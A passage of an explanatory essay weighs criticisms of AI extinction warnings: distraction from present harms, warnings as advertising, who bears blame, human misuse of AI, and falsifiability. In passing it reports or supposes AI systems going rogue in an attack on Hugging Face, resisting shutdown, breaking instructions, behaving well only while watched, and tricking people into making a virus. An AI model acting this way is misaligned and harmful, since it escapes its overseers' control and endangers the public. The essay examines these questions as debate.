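The result is strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. But a survey participant can worry about two things at once without giving anything up, whereas parliaments have limited time, newspapers have limited space and research funders have limited money. The experiments measured none of these, and they can't show the effect of years of headlines. Critics could test their claim by counting hearings, grants and articles on present harms before and after a prominent warning about extinction.

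Talk of extinction may not attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when messages described nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. If they are right, talk of extinction draws less attention away from present harms than campaigners against those harms feared.

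### Whether the warnings are advertising

Bender and Hanna also argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and promises of paradise both exaggerate what AI can do. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors and persuade governments that only existing companies can be trusted with the technology.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it. According to a copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories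 were anonymous. People who sign anonymously get no personal publicity, so at least that motive doesn't explain their signatures.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, however, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so it was not a revolt against the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. The letter asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, and signing it committed nobody to stop anything. On its own, the letter is about equally consistent with sincere fear and careful public relations.

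Sacrifices are better evidence of whether the warnings are sincere. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the companies were gambling with humanity's future. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, though any company might do that after a serious and embarrassing accident. The warnings would also be a risky sales technique, because a reputation for dangerous products can cost money. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials were concerned about what it could do.

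Company staff also seem to believe what they say about the technology's power. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. Anthropic ran and published the survey, so a sceptic may discount it. But staff who only wanted to promote AI probably wouldn't predict that it could soon do their own jobs.

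The staff of AI companies can be sincere and still be wrong. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to work at one, and once there they work among others who agree. In a series of interviews by Palisade Research, Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that its speakers are not a representative sample.

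The companies have also kept developing their models. In October, three months after Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Axios reports that signatories said no company could slow down alone. Irving disagrees. According to SmartMania, he thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop.

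The claim that the fear is only advertising therefore doesn't fit the evidence. Butler, Turing and Wiener also expressed the same fear long before anyone had an AI product to sell. Critics can still make the more modest objection that companies benefit from being thought powerful and responsible, whether or not their staff are sincere. That is a good reason to want outside evidence for companies' claims about what their systems can do.

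### Who gets the blame

When a newspaper says that an AI system "went rogue", readers may forget that people built it, chose its permissions and switched it on. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues made this complaint in 2023 in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the harms come from the actions of people and corporations, and objected to the letter's talk of powerful digital minds. The writer Ted Chiang compared AI to a management consultancy in *The New Yorker* that year. Executives who want to dismiss workers can say they are only following consultants' advice, and AI could give them the same excuse.

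Chiang's worry is reasonable, and it applies most strongly to the gradual route. If a bank's software refuses a loan and no employee can explain or reverse the decision, the customer has nobody to argue with. Saeri and colleagues describe a related problem, in which so many organisations share responsibility for a risk that none of them acts on it.

But describing a system as aiming at something doesn't excuse the people who made it. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite precisely because the dog acts without orders. The Delphi panel provides some evidence for this view. Its experts rated AI systems as a serious danger, yet they assigned high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. California likewise sued OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

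Investigators also can't leave out the machine's behaviour, because OpenAI's mistakes alone did not explain the Hugging Face attack. They can ask in the same investigation what a system was aiming at and who allowed it to pursue that aim.

### People using AI to dominate others

Chiang said in 2021 that most fears of AI are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it against people. Many researchers also worry more about human users than about machines. O'Donovan and colleagues report that one researcher did not fear a rogue AI like HAL, but did fear how people would use much stupider systems for their own benefit. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and that most saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. The sample was small,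 but the finding agrees with the larger surveys.

The experts in the Delphi study distinguished the two dangers less clearly. In the scenario where nothing changes, their ratings for concentration of power and for AI with conflicting goals were only about one point apart, and the 95% confidence interval for concentration of power runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

The two dangers also make each other worse. A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, would depend on the machines continuing to obey, and rivals might feel forced to hand over their own defences to machines to keep up. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit focused on AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate decisions about whom to kill in war.

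The objection does point to a weakness in proposals that deal only with disobedient machines, because a tyrant would want obedient ones. Protecting human agency in general, rather than that of a few owners, also depends on who gives the machines their orders.

### Whether anything could prove the warnings wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, compares the predictions of extinction to religious arguments. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her as saying that it must be possible to prove or disprove scientific claims. The predictions give few details. In one common scenario, an AI system releases an engineered virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making one fails unless every step goes right, in the right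 order. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, answers that a much more intelligent system could trick a person into doing the work.

People who expect catastrophe often say they don't need to know how it would happen, just as someone playing chess against a far stronger player can predict the loss without predicting the moves. But the chess prediction rests on millions of games between strong and weak players, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

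Most of the claims behind the warnings can be tested, and some have already done badly. The shutdown experiments were a fair test of whether models have a drive to survive, and the results counted against the idea, at least in that setting. Experiments have also refuted the critics' claim that AI can only match ordinary people at persuasion. Hubinger and Williams have given dates for their predictions, unlike many people who predict disaster, although a safe decade would not disprove a prediction made with less than 100% probability.

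Khlaaf's criticism is strongest against believers who count every result as support for their view. If they call a model dangerous when it breaks its instructions and assume it is hiding its intentions when it follows them, no test could reassure them. Capable systems might behave well only while someone is watching, so believers can't dismiss that possibility, but they can say in advance what would lower their estimate of the risk. For example, they could lower it if agents kept to their limits in thousands of long tasks where breaking them would have helped the agents, and showed no sign of recognising a test. Sceptics can likewise name the behaviour that would raise their estimate.
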